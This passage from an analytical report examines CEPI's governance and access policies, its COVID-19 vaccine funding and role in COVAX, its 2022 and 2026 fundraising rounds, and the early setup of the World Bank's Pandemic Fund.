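Both reviews also relied on CEPI, which commissioned them, supplied the confidential documents and arranged most of the interviews. For the COVID-19 review, the researchers interviewed nine people, all from CEPI, and Halabi and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller study would need similar access to CEPI's partners. In a mid-term review published by CEPI (2021), the reviewers rated CEPI's application of its access provisions as "solid", but noted that nobody could judge the provisions' real effect until the vaccines were used in an epidemic.

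### Changes since the revision

MSF got part of what it had asked for. By November 2019, CEPI's board had an Equitable Access Committee, and in March 2020 MSF wrote that the committee reviewed all funding agreements and that MSF was "cautiously optimistic". However, MSF had wanted independent experts, and this is a committee of the board.

The committee has been less active than that description suggests. CEPI's staff told the O'Neill reviewers that turnover had disrupted its meetings, and the reviewers found no lasting arrangement for keeping the committee informed during the chikungunya projects. They recommended written criteria for when staff should refer a question to the committee, which suggests that staff had been using their own judgement.

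In 2022, the reviewers also suggested adding a civil society representative to the committee. Hatchett and Wheatley replied that CEPI chooses board members for their competence, not to represent a constituency. They noted that three of the committee's five members came from low- and middle-income countries.

CEPI's approach to pricing has moved further in MSF's direction. By 2022, CEPI sought, as standard practice, a specific price commitment in new agreements, such as a formula based on production costs with a right to audit them, or a cap on prices that vary by market. If CEPI gets these terms, they are probably stronger than anything in the revised policy. But CEPI negotiates them case by case, and outsiders can't easily find out when it fails to get them. Green (2023) reported in *Vaccine org CEPI under pressure to share pricing agreements* that in December 2023 activist groups were still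 calling on CEPI to publish its pricing terms. MSF, Public Citizen and two other groups made the same request in Public Citizen's *Letter to CEPI*.

CEPI's *Equitable Access Framework* (2023) added guidance on how to put the policy into practice and named transparency as a core principle. The short policy stayed in force, and CEPI's *Equitable Access Committee Terms of Reference* (2026) still refer to it when describing the skills that members need. They also make the Executive Director of Access and Business Development the committee's secretary, so an executive whose job includes winning partners supports the committee that oversees those partners' terms.

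### Influence without accountability

Some scholars see disputes like this one as a general problem with partnerships between governments, foundations and companies. *COVAX and the rise of the 'super public private partnership' for global health* (Storeng, de Bengy Puyvallée and Stein, 2021) argues that the complicated structure of COVAX, the COVID-19 vaccine-sharing scheme that CEPI helped to lead, gave drug companies substantial power and made public representation, transparency and accountability hard to achieve. Legge and Kim (2020) objected that talks on global cooperation had moved from WHO to a public–private partnership sponsored by the G20. Every member state has a vote at WHO, so such a move matters most to poorer countries.

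CEPI's voting rules give only modest support to this criticism as it applies to foundations. Foundations have one board seat, and their money gives them extra weight only in the Investors Council. Companies have no reserved seats, although their executives can sit on the board as individuals.

Influence is more likely to come through the eight independent seats. A board committee nominates people for these seats, and the board ratifies its choices (CEPI, 2026). Rajeev Venkayya, the head of the drug company Takeda's vaccine business, chaired the committee in early 2019. Its other four members included Trevor Mundel of the Gates Foundation and an official from the German research ministry. A company executive and a foundation executive therefore helped choose the people who hold two thirds of the board's votes. Athersuch objected that Venkayya was running the search to fill Liu's seat, and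 asked whether anyone would let MSF appoint the industry representative. CEPI answered that the committee drew up its shortlists together.

Foundations and companies also supply much of CEPI's expertise. CEPI's *SAC meeting summary April 2023* (2023) lists two Gates Foundation employees and a scientist from the drug company GSK on its Scientific Advisory Committee. The committee helps to set CEPI's agenda. It recommended work on chikungunya and Rift Valley fever in September 2018, and CEPI invited proposals for both in January 2019. However, the committee can't direct the board, and without members from companies or foundations it would struggle to find people who had taken a vaccine through late trials. The membership list is evidence that CEPI listens to these organisations, but not that they control it.

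The contracts are firmer evidence of foundation influence. Some of the chikungunya agreements use the Gates Foundation's framework for working out what a product should cost, and CEPI's COVID-19 agreements tended to follow a Wellcome statement on sharing research data. This influence did not require winning a vote. In these cases it probably helped access, as Wellcome's influence did when its lawyers worked on the 2017 policy. In its letter, MSF blamed the companies and the board for the revision and did not single out the foundations.

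The companies influenced the revision mainly because they were free to refuse CEPI's terms. Venkayya's board seat may have helped them, but a board with no industry members would still have needed manufacturers to sign. Different voting rules would not have changed that, but a larger CEPI budget might have, as might an agreement among funders to insist on the same terms.

The criticism is strongest on accountability. Government representatives on the board answer to ministers, and foundation representatives answer to their trustees, but the eight independent members answer to no outside body. In 2022, four of the eight came from low- and middle-income countries, but no rule reserves seats for the countries where outbreaks are most likely. People outside CEPI have to rely on its documents, and the civil society representatives interviewed in the chikungunya review had seen only a template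 contract and companies' filings with US regulators. The O'Neill Institute recommended that CEPI build a searchable register of the rights it holds, showing when each one starts and what triggers it. Publishing the register would restore part of what the 2017 policy promised.

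## CEPI in the COVID-19 pandemic

CEPI announced its first three COVID-19 vaccine projects on 23 January 2020, 16 days after scientists identified the new coronavirus and a week before WHO declared an international emergency. CEPI was three years old and had not yet raised the $1 billion it originally wanted. According to its *Board of Directors' Report and Annual Accounts 2020* (2023), CEPI received $1,459 million in 2020, more than three times its total for the previous three years. Nearly all of the new money came from governments.

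### January to June 2020

Two of the first three projects went to organisations that CEPI was already funding. CEPI had funded the American company Inovio since 2018 to develop a DNA vaccine against MERS, which is also a coronavirus (CEPI, 2020). It had funded the University of Queensland since 2019 to develop a "molecular clamp", which holds a viral surface protein in its natural shape so that the immune system learns to recognise the protein as it appears on the virus. Both technologies are platforms, meaning that developers can adapt them to a new virus by inserting a new genetic or protein sequence.

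The third recipient, Moderna, was new to CEPI. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) had helped Moderna design its mRNA vaccine and was going to run the first human trial. CEPI paid Moderna to make the vaccine.

| Date in 2020 | What CEPI did | Earlier CEPI project |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Announced up to $9 million for Inovio, for preclinical work and phase 1 | MERS and Lassa vaccines, up to $56 million |
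| 23 January | Announced a project with the University of Queensland | Molecular clamp, up to $10.6 million |
| 23 January | Signed with Moderna | None |
| 29 January | Signed with CureVac for an mRNA vaccine | Framework agreement, February 2019 |
| To 14 February | Held an open call for proposals | |
| 18–20 March | Signed with the University of Hong Kong, the Institut Pasteur and Novavax | |
| 9 April | Signed with Clover, a Chinese company | |
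| 11 May | Signed a second, much larger agreement with Novavax | |
| 4 June | Signed with AstraZeneca to manufacture Oxford's vaccine | Oxford's MERS vaccine, in a grant of up to $19 million |

The signing dates come from the O'Neill Institute's review of the contracts, and the figure for Inovio comes from the investor site Zacks. Inovio signed its COVID-19 agreement on 19 March, eight weeks after CEPI announced the project, so CEPI completed its contracts slightly more slowly than its announcements suggest.

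Oxford was not among the January recipients, but it had an earlier grant. Wellcome's *CEPI can develop new vaccines to fight epidemics* lists up to $19 million for Oxford's Jenner Institute and the drug company Janssen, mainly for a MERS vaccine. Oxford's MERS and COVID-19 vaccines both use a harmless chimpanzee virus to carry a coronavirus gene into the body, so the researchers had already made and tested a very similar vaccine.

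CEPI also had money to start with. By January 2020 it had raised over $750 million and committed $456 million, which left nearly $300 million uncommitted. Donors had paid in only about $407 million by the end of 2019, but vaccine grants are paid out over several years, so CEPI could begin new work before the rest arrived.

In its *Call for Proposals* (2020), CEPI gave applicants two weeks to respond and asked for proven technologies that could work at large scale. 114 organisations replied, according to the mid-term review CEPI published in 2021. Of the first nine vaccine candidates CEPI funded, four came from organisations it had funded before.

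In January, CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, had described going from gene sequence to human trials in 16 weeks as an aspiration. Moderna took about nine weeks and Oxford just under 15. Oxford's result is decent evidence that the earlier grants saved time, but Moderna was faster without an earlier CEPI grant, so its result doesn't support that conclusion.

### Where the money came from

In March 2020 CEPI estimated that it needed $2 billion for COVID-19 vaccines. Its table of investors lists about $1.73 billion for that purpose across CEPI 1.0 and 2.0. Foundations and other private donors gave about $75 million of this, or 4%, compared with the 43% that foundations had promised at CEPI's launch. The United Kingdom, Germany, Norway and Saudi Arabia were among the largest government donors.

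Norway gave CEPI $4 million in February. In late March, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced another 2.2 billion kroner, a little over $200 million, which roughly doubled what Norway had given CEPI before the pandemic.

Most of this was money that Norway did not plan to pay until later. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), set up in 2006 to raise money for Gavi, borrows against governments' long-term promises. IFFIm (2020) describes how the arrangement worked for CEPI:

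1. Norway promised IFFIm 2 billion kroner, in ten instalments from 2021 to 2030.
2. IFFIm sold bonds to investors on the strength of that promise.
3. The proceeds went to Gavi, which passed them to CEPI.
4. Norway's instalments repay the investors.

According to a Gavi board paper, CEPI wanted the money in June 2020, six months before the first instalment was due. Trading later funding for earlier funding is very worthwhile for vaccine research in a pandemic, because the results of a trial that could be funded in 2020 would be nearly useless if they arrived in 2030.

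The borrowing costs money, though. Ten yearly payments of 200 million kroner, starting a year after the loan, would repay a loan of about 1.9 billion kroner at 1% interest, but only about 1.6 billion at 4%. Interest rates were close to zero in 2020, so the cost was small. The arrangement also commits money from Norway's future aid budgets, and it doesn't increase the total that Norway eventually pays.

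CEPI could use this route quickly because it had used it before. In July 2019, IFFIm issued bonds against an earlier Norwegian pledge of 600 million kroner for CEPI's ordinary work. A new organisation would have had to negotiate all the agreements during an emergency.

CEPI still received money faster than it could use it. It spent $458 million in 2020, less than a third of what it received, although it also paid developers a net $236 million in advance for work they had not yet done. Some lag was unavoidable because large trials and factory contracts take time.

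### What happened to the vaccines

By the end of 2020, CEPI had invested up to $1.2 billion in 11 vaccine candidates. The Novavax and Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccines were each due to get close to $400 million, and Clover's more than $300 million. The other eight shared roughly a tenth of the total.

KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* reports that CEPI helped develop seven COVID-19 vaccines that regulators in at least one country licensed for use. The Moderna and Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccines had emergency authorisation by the end of 2020. The other five, from Novavax, Biological E of India, SK bioscience of South Korea, Clover and the University of Hong Kong, followed between late 2021 and the end of 2022.

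Four candidates failed. The University of Queensland's clamp vaccine contained a fragment of an HIV protein that caused false positive HIV tests in some trial volunteers, and the university abandoned it in December 2020. The Institut Pasteur's candidate produced too weak an immune response. CureVac's was less than 50% effective in its large trial, and Inovio's never received authorisation.

Seven of the 11 candidates succeeded, a far higher rate than the 4.5–41% chance of getting through phase 2 that published estimates implied. But COVID-19 was an unusually favourable case. The virus turned out to be a fairly easy target, trials could finish quickly because cases were so widespread, and governments were paying for factories before anyone had results. The same success rate is unlikely for Lassa fever or Nipah.

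Three of the four failures, Inovio, Queensland and CureVac, came from organisations that CEPI had funded before the pandemic. That funding gave CEPI a fast start, but Oxford was the only earlier grantee to succeed. Its vaccine mattered enormously. This is roughly how a portfolio of risky research should look, but it means the value of CEPI's earlier work depends very heavily on how much credit it deserves for Oxford.

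Some people interviewed for the mid-term review thought too many of CEPI's vaccine candidates targeted the same part of the virus, the spike protein. If the spike had been the wrong target, most of the portfolio could have failed. It turned out to be the right target, so the concentration did no harm. These interviewees also thought CEPI needed much larger investments to get vaccines registered in time.

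### What CEPI got in return

CEPI split many of its contracts into two steps because it had little time to negotiate. Step 1 agreements released money quickly for early development and left most of the access terms for later. Step 2 agreements provided much more money and had stronger terms, including a public health licence.

The weakness is that a company may never need step 2. Moderna signed only a step 1 agreement, received about $1 million, and then had a much richer customer in the US government. CEPI was left with almost no control over one of the two most successful vaccines in its portfolio. Some CEPI insiders interviewed by the O'Neill Institute thought it could have demanded modest concessions even at step 1, while others thought that getting any working vaccine quickly justified the risk. Moderna probably would not have conceded much for $1 million.

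CEPI's main aim in the larger contracts was to secure doses. It wanted companies to offer COVAX, the international vaccine-buying scheme, first refusal on the output CEPI had funded. In June 2020, AstraZeneca agreed with CEPI and Gavi to supply 300 million doses.

The O'Neill review calls access to the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine CEPI's most visible success apart from its part in setting up COVAX. By mid-November 2021 AstraZeneca and its partners had supplied two billion doses, about two thirds of them to low- and lower-middle-income countries. CEPI's contract explains only part of this result. Only a little over 175 million doses went through COVAX, and most of those that reached poorer countries came by other routes, largely because the Serum Institute of India made the vaccine under licence and India used it at home. Oxford and AstraZeneca had also promised to sell the vaccine at no profit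 during the pandemic.

The second-step agreements had produced less by then. When the O'Neill reviewers finished in April 2022, WHO had granted an emergency use listing to only one of the vaccines under these agreements, and COVAX could not distribute a vaccine without that listing.

### CEPI's part in COVAX

CEPI, Gavi and WHO launched COVAX in April 2020, with UNICEF as a delivery partner. CEPI handled research and manufacturing, Gavi bought the doses, WHO set policy and helped allocate them, and UNICEF organised procurement and shipping. A technical group reviewed each vaccine project, a second committee recommended investments, and CEPI's board made the final decisions on investing CEPI's own money.

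Donors paid for COVAX doses for 92 poorer countries, and richer countries could join by paying for their own. In theory, this gave every country a reason to join. A rich country that had ordered a vaccine that failed would still have access to others through COVAX, and its payments would give COVAX the buying power to order early.

Most rich countries bought vaccines directly from companies instead of through COVAX. COVAX had hoped to ship 950 million doses to self-financing countries by the end of 2021, but by the end of 2023 it had shipped them just over 200 million. In practice COVAX became an aid programme that competed with its own donors for vaccines.

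The fullest assessment is RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), carried out with two other consultancies. According to Gavi, it was the first formal evaluation that CEPI, Gavi, UNICEF and WHO had commissioned together. The evaluators compared COVAX's aims with what happened, using documents, 67 interviews at global and regional level, six country case studies and an online survey. They had no comparison group because they could not observe what would have happened without COVAX.

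The interview and survey evidence comes mostly from insiders. Of the 31 people interviewed about the buying scheme, 28 worked for Gavi, WHO or UNICEF, and two for CEPI. Only 133 of the 826 people invited to take the survey replied, and about two thirds of those represented COVAX in countries or regions. Of the respondents, 67% reported that COVAX's money made a notable or significant contribution to vaccinating target groups. This result is useful, but it is close to self-assessment and much less reliable than the figures on deliveries.

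| Measure | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doses delivered by the end of 2021 | 2 billion | Almost 1 billion |
| Of these, doses for the 92 poorer countries | 950 million | 833 million |
| Doses for refugees and displaced people | 50 million by the end of 2021 | About 2.5 million by the end of 2023 |

By the end of 2023, COVAX had delivered almost 2 billion doses to 146 countries. It supplied about 13% of the doses distributed worldwide, but 74% of those that reached low-income countries.

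COVAX's doses came late. Its deliveries were only starting to increase in July 2021, by which time high-income countries had all given an average of one dose per person. Before 2022 COVAX depended too heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute, whose exports stopped for much of 2021 when India needed the vaccine itself. Having 11 vaccine candidates did not protect against this, because most of the others were not ready.

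In 2022 the shortage became a surplus. Rich countries donated large quantities of vaccine they no longer wanted, and COVAX had to renegotiate its own orders to avoid waste. By then fewer people wanted to be vaccinated. Money for delivering vaccines within countries had also been slow to come, and had not arrived when the first doses did. At the end of 2023, only 36% of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose.

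The usual estimate is that COVAX prevented 2.7 million deaths by the end of 2022. It comes from modelling that Gavi commissioned from Imperial College London. In the same model, all vaccines together prevented 13.3 million deaths in the 92 countries, so COVAX accounts for about a fifth. COVAX had prevented only 857,000 deaths by the end of 2021, when the shortage was worst.

RTI International dropped its planned study of deaths prevented, so its evaluation repeats this estimate without testing it. The estimate covers all the vaccines COVAX supplied, including donations that rich countries might have sent directly if COVAX had not existed. The existence of COVAX therefore probably prevented fewer than 2.7 million deaths, though still a very large number on any reasonable assumption.

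RTI International cites two other estimates of how many lives more equal vaccine sharing would have saved. Wells and Galvani calculated that about 157,000 more people would have lived if every country had received enough doses for 20% of its population before any country got more. With a threshold of 40%, the figure was about 599,000. Moore and colleagues estimated that full sharing would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. Full sharing was never politically likely, and RTI International concludes that any future scheme has to work even when rich countries buy doses for themselves.

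### Compared with Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to develop, manufacture and buy COVID-19 vaccines, began in May 2020 with almost $10 billion, about eight times what CEPI had put into vaccines by the end of 2020. Halabi and colleagues report that the programme backed six candidates and had bought more than a billion doses by March 2021, all for people in the United States. That is about three for every resident. The French, German and Indian governments also funded manufacturers directly.

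CEPI signed with Moderna in January, almost four months before Warp Speed existed, but parts of the US government were also at work by then. NIAID was already designing Moderna's vaccine with the company and preparing the first trial. If CEPI had not paid for the trial doses, NIAID could very probably have found the $1 million for them. CEPI may have saved a few days or weeks, which mattered a lot at that stage of a pandemic, but Moderna's vaccine would almost certainly have existed without it.

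The British government was also paying for the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, and the United States promised AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion in May 2020, two weeks before CEPI and Gavi signed their agreement with the company. CEPI's money in June therefore probably made little difference to whether the vaccine was developed. Its 2018 grant for the MERS vaccine may have mattered more, since hardly anyone else would pay for such work then. The agreement with CEPI and Gavi also set aside 300 million doses for countries that were not part of the other negotiations.

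Novavax is the best example of CEPI's speed. CEPI committed several hundred million dollars in May 2020, when Novavax was a small company that had never brought a vaccine to market. Operation Warp Speed followed with $1.6 billion in July. CEPI's early money let Novavax book factories and start trials about two months sooner than it otherwise might have, but manufacturing problems then delayed the vaccine until the end of 2021, which eliminated most of the benefit.

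Biological E, SK bioscience, Clover and the University of Hong Kong were not part of Warp Speed. CEPI's money was probably more important to them, although other governments also supported some of them. Their vaccines mostly arrived when supply was no longer the problem.

No one has properly measured CEPI's contribution to COVID-19 vaccines. The joint evaluation left out research and manufacturing, so it did not assess CEPI's vaccine work, and the mid-term review covers events only up to August 2020. On the available evidence, large state programmes did most to get vaccines made quickly, while CEPI mainly contributed early work on coronaviruses and a way for countries without such programmes to get doses. CEPI also let governments such as Norway's fund a portfolio of vaccine candidates that they could not have run alone. The United States first contributed to CEPI in 2020. Its contributions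 since then total $217 million according to KFF, which is around 2% of Operation Warp Speed's initial budget.

CEPI had too little money to secure vaccine doses early. In January 2020 it could afford research grants of a few million dollars, but reserving factory space costs hundreds of millions, which it first had to raise. By the time it signed with AstraZeneca, the United States had already ordered doses. With $2 billion available in March, CEPI could have ordered sooner, but governments could still have banned exports.

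The pandemic also disrupted CEPI's original work. CEPI moved substantial funding out of its programmes for diseases such as Lassa fever and Nipah, and six earlier grantees switched some of their effort to COVID-19. By the end of 2020, CEPI reported a $357 million funding gap for its original priority diseases, and several vaccines for those diseases were behind schedule in reaching human trials. Some money later moved the other way, with CEPI carrying $236 million of its COVID-19 funds into the period that began in 2022, according to Devex's *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment*.

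## CEPI's fundraising rounds of 2022 and 2026

Foundations have paid for a shrinking share of CEPI's core work, its planned research on epidemic diseases, while their share of CEPI's total funding has grown. Both trends follow from CEPI's April 2026 overview of its investors, which lists $4,328 million in funding since 2017.

| Money counted | Share from foundations and other private donors |
|---|---|
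| Core work, CEPI 1.0 (2017–2021) | About 24% |
| Core work, CEPI 2.0 (2022–2026) | About 19% |
| COVID-19 work, both periods | About 4% |
| All money, CEPI 1.0 | About 11% |
| All money, CEPI 2.0 | About 17% |
| All money since 2017 | 13.5% |

Emergency money for COVID-19 explains why the two trends move in opposite directions. In the first period, private donors gave about $24 of every $100 of core money. Emergency money, nearly all of it from governments, added at least another $118, and $24 out of $218 is 11%. CEPI raised roughly $2 billion in each period, but emergency money made up more than half of the first total and less than a third of the second. As emergency money fell, private donors' share of the total rose back towards their share of core money.

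The core figures are the better measure of whether governments took over from foundations, because a pandemic brings in government money that would never have gone to Lassa fever or Nipah. By that measure, governments took on more of the cost, but slowly. The two foundations promised 43% of the launch money, and private donors eventually accounted for 24% of core funding in that first period and 19% in the second. Private donors gave more dollars for core work in the second period than in the first, but government core funding grew faster.

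### The 2022 round

In January 2022 the Gates Foundation and Wellcome pledged $150 million each to CEPI, up from $100 million each in 2017. Wellcome announced the pledges ahead of a pledging summit that March, and called on world leaders to support CEPI. The money was for both the COVID-19 response and longer-term preparedness, so the 19% core share depends partly on how CEPI divided the money between the two.

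CEPI wanted to raise $3.5 billion for the five years to 2026, mainly to cut the time needed to develop a vaccine against a new disease to 100 days, a goal it calls the 100 Days Mission. It raised just over $1.5 billion at the summit.

The pledges that Devex listed add up to the announced total only if they include $236 million that CEPI carried over from its COVID-19 work, so new pledges came to about $1.3 billion, or 37% of the target. CEPI had over $1 billion of the total in place before the summit opened, counting the carried-over money, so the summit added only about $480 million.

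CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, told Devex that several expected donors had not been ready to announce anything, and that some countries had pledged for less than the full five years. He called the result, including commitments he still expected, "a better start, actually, towards a much larger goal" than at CEPI's founding. The dollar total after the summit was higher than at CEPI's launch, but it was 44% of the target, compared with 46% at the launch.

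Hatchett also thought it was harder to raise money for research than for other kinds of health aid. Donors know what they will get when they buy vaccines, but research may produce nothing. Jaume Vidal of Health Action International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, pointed to competition for money and political attention. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria was about to ask for $18 billion, and patients' groups and other civil society organisations campaign for it. CEPI has far fewer such supporters, probably because most of the people it might save don't know that they are at risk. Barrett saw the same weakness in the smallpox campaign.

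More money arrived later, and CEPI's overview records roughly $2.1 billion for the second period, about 60% of the target. Private donors account for around $360 million of that, only about $60 million more than the two January pledges, so most of the later money came from governments.

### Whether the early pledges moved governments

The order of events in 2022 fits the idea of foundation seed money better than the order in 2017 did. The foundations announced their pledges first and publicly urged governments to follow. The United Kingdom then pledged £160 million ($211 million) and Japan $300 million, more than twice what Japan had promised at CEPI's launch.

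But the same order would appear if the donors had all settled their amounts in advance and CEPI had asked the most reliable ones to announce first, which is a sensible way to run a campaign. As in 2017, there is no sign of a matching offer, and coverage of the round quotes no government crediting the foundations with its decision. Jenny Blair of PATH, a global health nonprofit, expected later pledges to follow governments' budget cycles, which would happen with or without a foundation's announcement.

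The foundations also failed to keep some existing donors. Canada and Saudi Arabia, which had previously given CEPI $88.8 million and $150 million respectively, did not pledge at the summit. Their earlier contributions totaled about 80% of what the two foundations had just promised.

The size of the foundations' pledges is another reason for doubt. In 2017 they pledged $200 million, a fifth of CEPI's $1 billion target, which was enough to make the rest look achievable. In 2022 they pledged $300 million toward a target of $3.5 billion. That was less than 9%, which would have done little to reassure a hesitant finance ministry.

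The foundations' early pledges may have led governments to pledge sooner, and perhaps led Britain and Japan to pledge more. There is little evidence of a larger effect. The 2026 round provides a further rough test, because this time governments have pledged without a new foundation pledge before theirs.

### Outside review of the second period

In February 2025, between the two rounds, CEPI published an independent mid-term review of CEPI 2.0 by two consultancies, Itad and Market Access Africa, with a response from its management (CEPI, 2025). The reviewers were asked to judge CEPI's strategy and way of working, including whether they were relevant and effective, how faithfully CEPI had followed them, and how well it was governed and managed. They were also asked to recommend improvements for the rest of the period. CEPI's management welcomed the review and described such assessments as necessary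 for its board and investors.

For donors deciding in 2026, CEPI's response to Bundibugyo virus that year probably carried more weight than the review.

### The 2026 round

CEPI estimates that its plan for 2027–2031, CEPI 3.0, will cost $3.6 billion. When it opened the fundraising round in February 2026, it had $1.1 billion and sought at least $2.5 billion more. *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks* (Ravelo, 2026) describes the $1.1 billion as early pledges from Germany plus funding for existing vaccine programmes carried over from philanthropic backers such as the Gates Foundation and Wellcome.

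Foundations and other private donors have given or promised CEPI a total of about $584 million since 2017, and CEPI has already spent much of it. At least half of the $1.1 billion must therefore have come from elsewhere, presumably from governments.

By 29 April, CEPI's overview listed new pledges for CEPI 3.0 from only two governments, Germany and the United Kingdom, and none from foundations. The British entry was $26.81 million. In May, CEPI (2026) announced €73.7 million from the European Union and $12 million from Singapore. In September, at an event during the UN General Assembly, CEPI (2026) announced $106 million from Norway and up to $134 million from the United Kingdom. Ethiopia also promised to continue its support, but the headline total of $240 million includes only the Norwegian and British figures.

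| Funder | Pledge in the 2022 round | Pledge in the 2026 round, to September |
|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation and Wellcome | $150 million each | No new pledge |
| Japan | $300 million | No new pledge |
| United Kingdom | £160 million ($211 million) | Up to £100 million ($134 million) |
| United States | $150 million over three years | No new pledge |
| Norway | $111 million | 1 billion kroner ($106 million) |
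| Germany | $87 million | Early pledges, included in the $1.1 billion |
| Singapore | $15 million | $12 million |

It isn't clear whether the £100 million includes the $26.81 million from April, which is about £20 million at the same exchange rate. The European money covers 2026 and 2027, but only 2027 falls under CEPI 3.0. With half of that money counted, the pledges announced from May to September total roughly $300 million, or about 12% of the $2.5 billion. If the April money is separate, adding it raises the share to about 13%.

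CEPI was still asking for the full $2.5 billion in September. No one, including the two foundations, appears to have made a later pledge by early December.

The foundations' absence so far is only weak evidence that they won't pledge, because they announced their 2017 and 2022 pledges in January, the first month of each funding period, and the next period starts in January 2027. CEPI is also raising money earlier than last time, when it held its summit more than two months into the new period. But it still has much more to raise. The Gates Foundation, Wellcome, Japan and the United States supplied about 58% of the new pledges in the 2022 round, and CEPI needs most of them to give again, or new donors to give similar amounts.

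Germany, the United Kingdom, the EU, Singapore and Norway all pledged in this round before any foundation had made a new pledge, so governments that already know CEPI do not need a foundation to go first. They may still have assumed that the foundations would give again. The small amounts pledged so far don't show that foundation pledges would have led governments to give more, because aid budgets were shrinking at the same time.

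### American and European money

The United States was never one of CEPI's main funders, but in 2022 it looked as if it might become one. Congress had just approved $100 million on top of the $150 million pledge, and Blair told Devex that $100 million could be the "new benchmark" for each year's funding. Funding did not stay at that level, and by KFF's count the United States has given $217 million since 2020, less than it would have given in three years at that rate.

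The clearest sign of current American policy is the Trump administration's plan to end all American funding for Gavi. According to the Center for Global Development, a research institute, the administration reaffirmed this plan at Gavi's 2025 pledging summit, and other donors did not fill the gap. Gavi had secured a little over $9 billion for 2026–2030, against a target of $11.9 billion.

The United States could in principle stop funding Gavi and still fund CEPI. CEPI also depends less on American money than Gavi does. American contributions make up about 5% of the funding CEPI has listed since 2017, though the 2022 pledge was closer to 12% of the new money in that round. The indirect effect on CEPI of a US cut to Gavi may be larger. The United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and the Gates Foundation have together provided 65% of Gavi's funding, and the last three are also among CEPI's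 largest donors. If Gavi has a shortfall, it will ask the same donors for more money.

The Gates Foundation's choices show how that competition might go. It pledged $1.6 billion to Gavi for the new period (CIDRAP, *Gates Foundation pledges $1.6 billion to bolster Gavi's childhood vaccine efforts*), more than ten times its 2022 pledge to CEPI. Bill Gates warned that "massive cuts to foreign aid" would probably cause more children to die that year than the year before. When children are losing access to existing vaccines, a foundation has good reason to pay for those first. Research on a disease that may never spread is easier to postpone, even if its expected benefit per dollar is high.

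Most of the new pledges to CEPI from European governments are flat or falling. The British pledge is at least a quarter smaller in pounds than in 2022, even if the April money comes on top of it. Norway has promised 1 billion kroner, the same amount it was preparing to give in 2017, and inflation has reduced its value since then. The EU is keeping its annual payment at the current level of about €37 million. It has promised nothing beyond 2027, probably because its seven-year budget ends that year. Five years at the same rate would total about €184 million, so the EU could still become one of the larger donors to CEPI 3.0.

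### What a shortfall would affect

CEPI 3.0 has three priorities: vaccines against the most dangerous viruses and viral families, platforms that developers can adapt quickly to an unknown virus, and networks for research, manufacturing and regulation that can start work as soon as an outbreak begins. Aurélia Nguyen, CEPI's deputy chief executive, told Ravelo that with full funding the plan could cover "over three-quarters of the threats that may emerge". CEPI made this estimate itself while raising money, and the figure does not show how coverage would fall with a smaller budget.

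After the 2022 summit, Hatchett did not name any programmes that CEPI would cut. He told Devex that CEPI had enough funding to start on the plan and would design its programmes so that it could adjust them as money came in. That is reasonable management, but it makes the effects of a shortfall hard for outsiders to see, since a project that CEPI never starts doesn't show up as a cancellation.

Part of the $1.1 billion CEPI already has is for existing vaccine programmes, so those are relatively safe. Work that CEPI hasn't started and the standing capacity it wants to keep ready between outbreaks depend much more on new pledges. Short pledges are a particular problem for standing capacity, which needs money every year, including years without outbreaks. A two- or three-year pledge can pay for a trial, but CEPI can't safely rely on it to promise a manufacturer five years of support.

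## How the Pandemic Fund was set up, who pays and who votes

The Pandemic Fund has depended on governments from the start, especially the United States. An expert panel advising the G20, a group of large economies, wanted about $10 billion a year for pandemic preparedness. The fund launched in November 2022 with $1.4 billion in pledges, some of it due in later years. By June 2025, pledges had reached $2.67 billion, about a quarter of what the panel wanted for a single year.

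### From $10 billion a year to $1.4 billion

In 2005, WHO's member states agreed to build the basic capacity to detect and contain outbreaks, but progress was slow. KFF lists several later calls for new international money for preparedness, including a 2019 proposal for a "Global Health Challenge Fund" from the Center for Global Development and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. Governments acted on these calls only after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

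In January 2021 the G20 set up its High Level Independent Panel on pandemic financing. That June, the panel recommended creating a Global Health Threats Fund at the World Bank to raise at least $10 billion a year. A month earlier, a separate international panel had suggested $5–10 billion a year. In March 2022, WHO and the World Bank also estimated that about $10 billion a year in outside money would be needed for five years.

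Nobody seems to have formally lowered this target. G20 finance ministers agreed in April 2022 to support a fund at the Bank, and each government then decided for itself how much to give. Pledges totaled just over $1 billion shortly before the Bank's board approved the fund at the end of June, and $1.4 billion by the launch.

The biggest reason the fund stayed small was probably the choice of where to look for money. Ravelo and Gold (2022), in *How a new pandemic preparedness fund at the World Bank could work*, reported that it would rely mainly on the aid budgets of large donors, at least in the near term, and would take nothing from the Bank's existing funds. In its white paper, the Bank insisted that the money be "truly additional" and not come out of other development work. That is hard to achieve with money from aid budgets when those budgets are fixed. Carolyn Reynolds of the Pandemic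 Action Network, a campaign group, had wanted all countries to contribute and the fund to look for money beyond aid.

The United States was a keen supporter of the fund and its largest donor, but its funding still fell far short. The Biden administration asked Congress for $500 million for the fund two years in a row. In December 2022 Congress authorised up to $1 billion a year for five years, but an authorisation only sets a ceiling, and by May 2023 Congress had appropriated nothing beyond existing COVID-19 emergency money. The same law limited the United States to a third of all contributions. The $1 billion ceiling therefore implied a fund of about $3 billion a year, so the United States was never planning for $10 billion.

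More than 100 countries reportedly asked for over $7 billion in the first round of grants, when the fund had $300 million to offer, so a lack of demand doesn't explain its small size. The WHO and World Bank's $10 billion estimate also covered vaccine access, research and manufacturing, which the fund's first grants left out, and this explains part of the gap between the estimate and the fund's size.

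### What the World Bank controls

The Pandemic Fund is a financial intermediary fund, a kind of trust fund that collects public and private money and passes it to other organisations to spend. The Bank hosts at least two dozen others, and KFF includes CEPI and the Global Fund among them. In the Pandemic Fund, the money moves in six steps:

1. A donor makes a pledge and then signs a contribution agreement with the Bank, which acts as trustee. The donor can pay at once or in instalments over up to eight years, but can't reserve the money for a particular country or project. A foundation also needs the governing board's approval before it can give.
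2. The Bank keeps the cash in low-risk, short-term investments until a project needs it.
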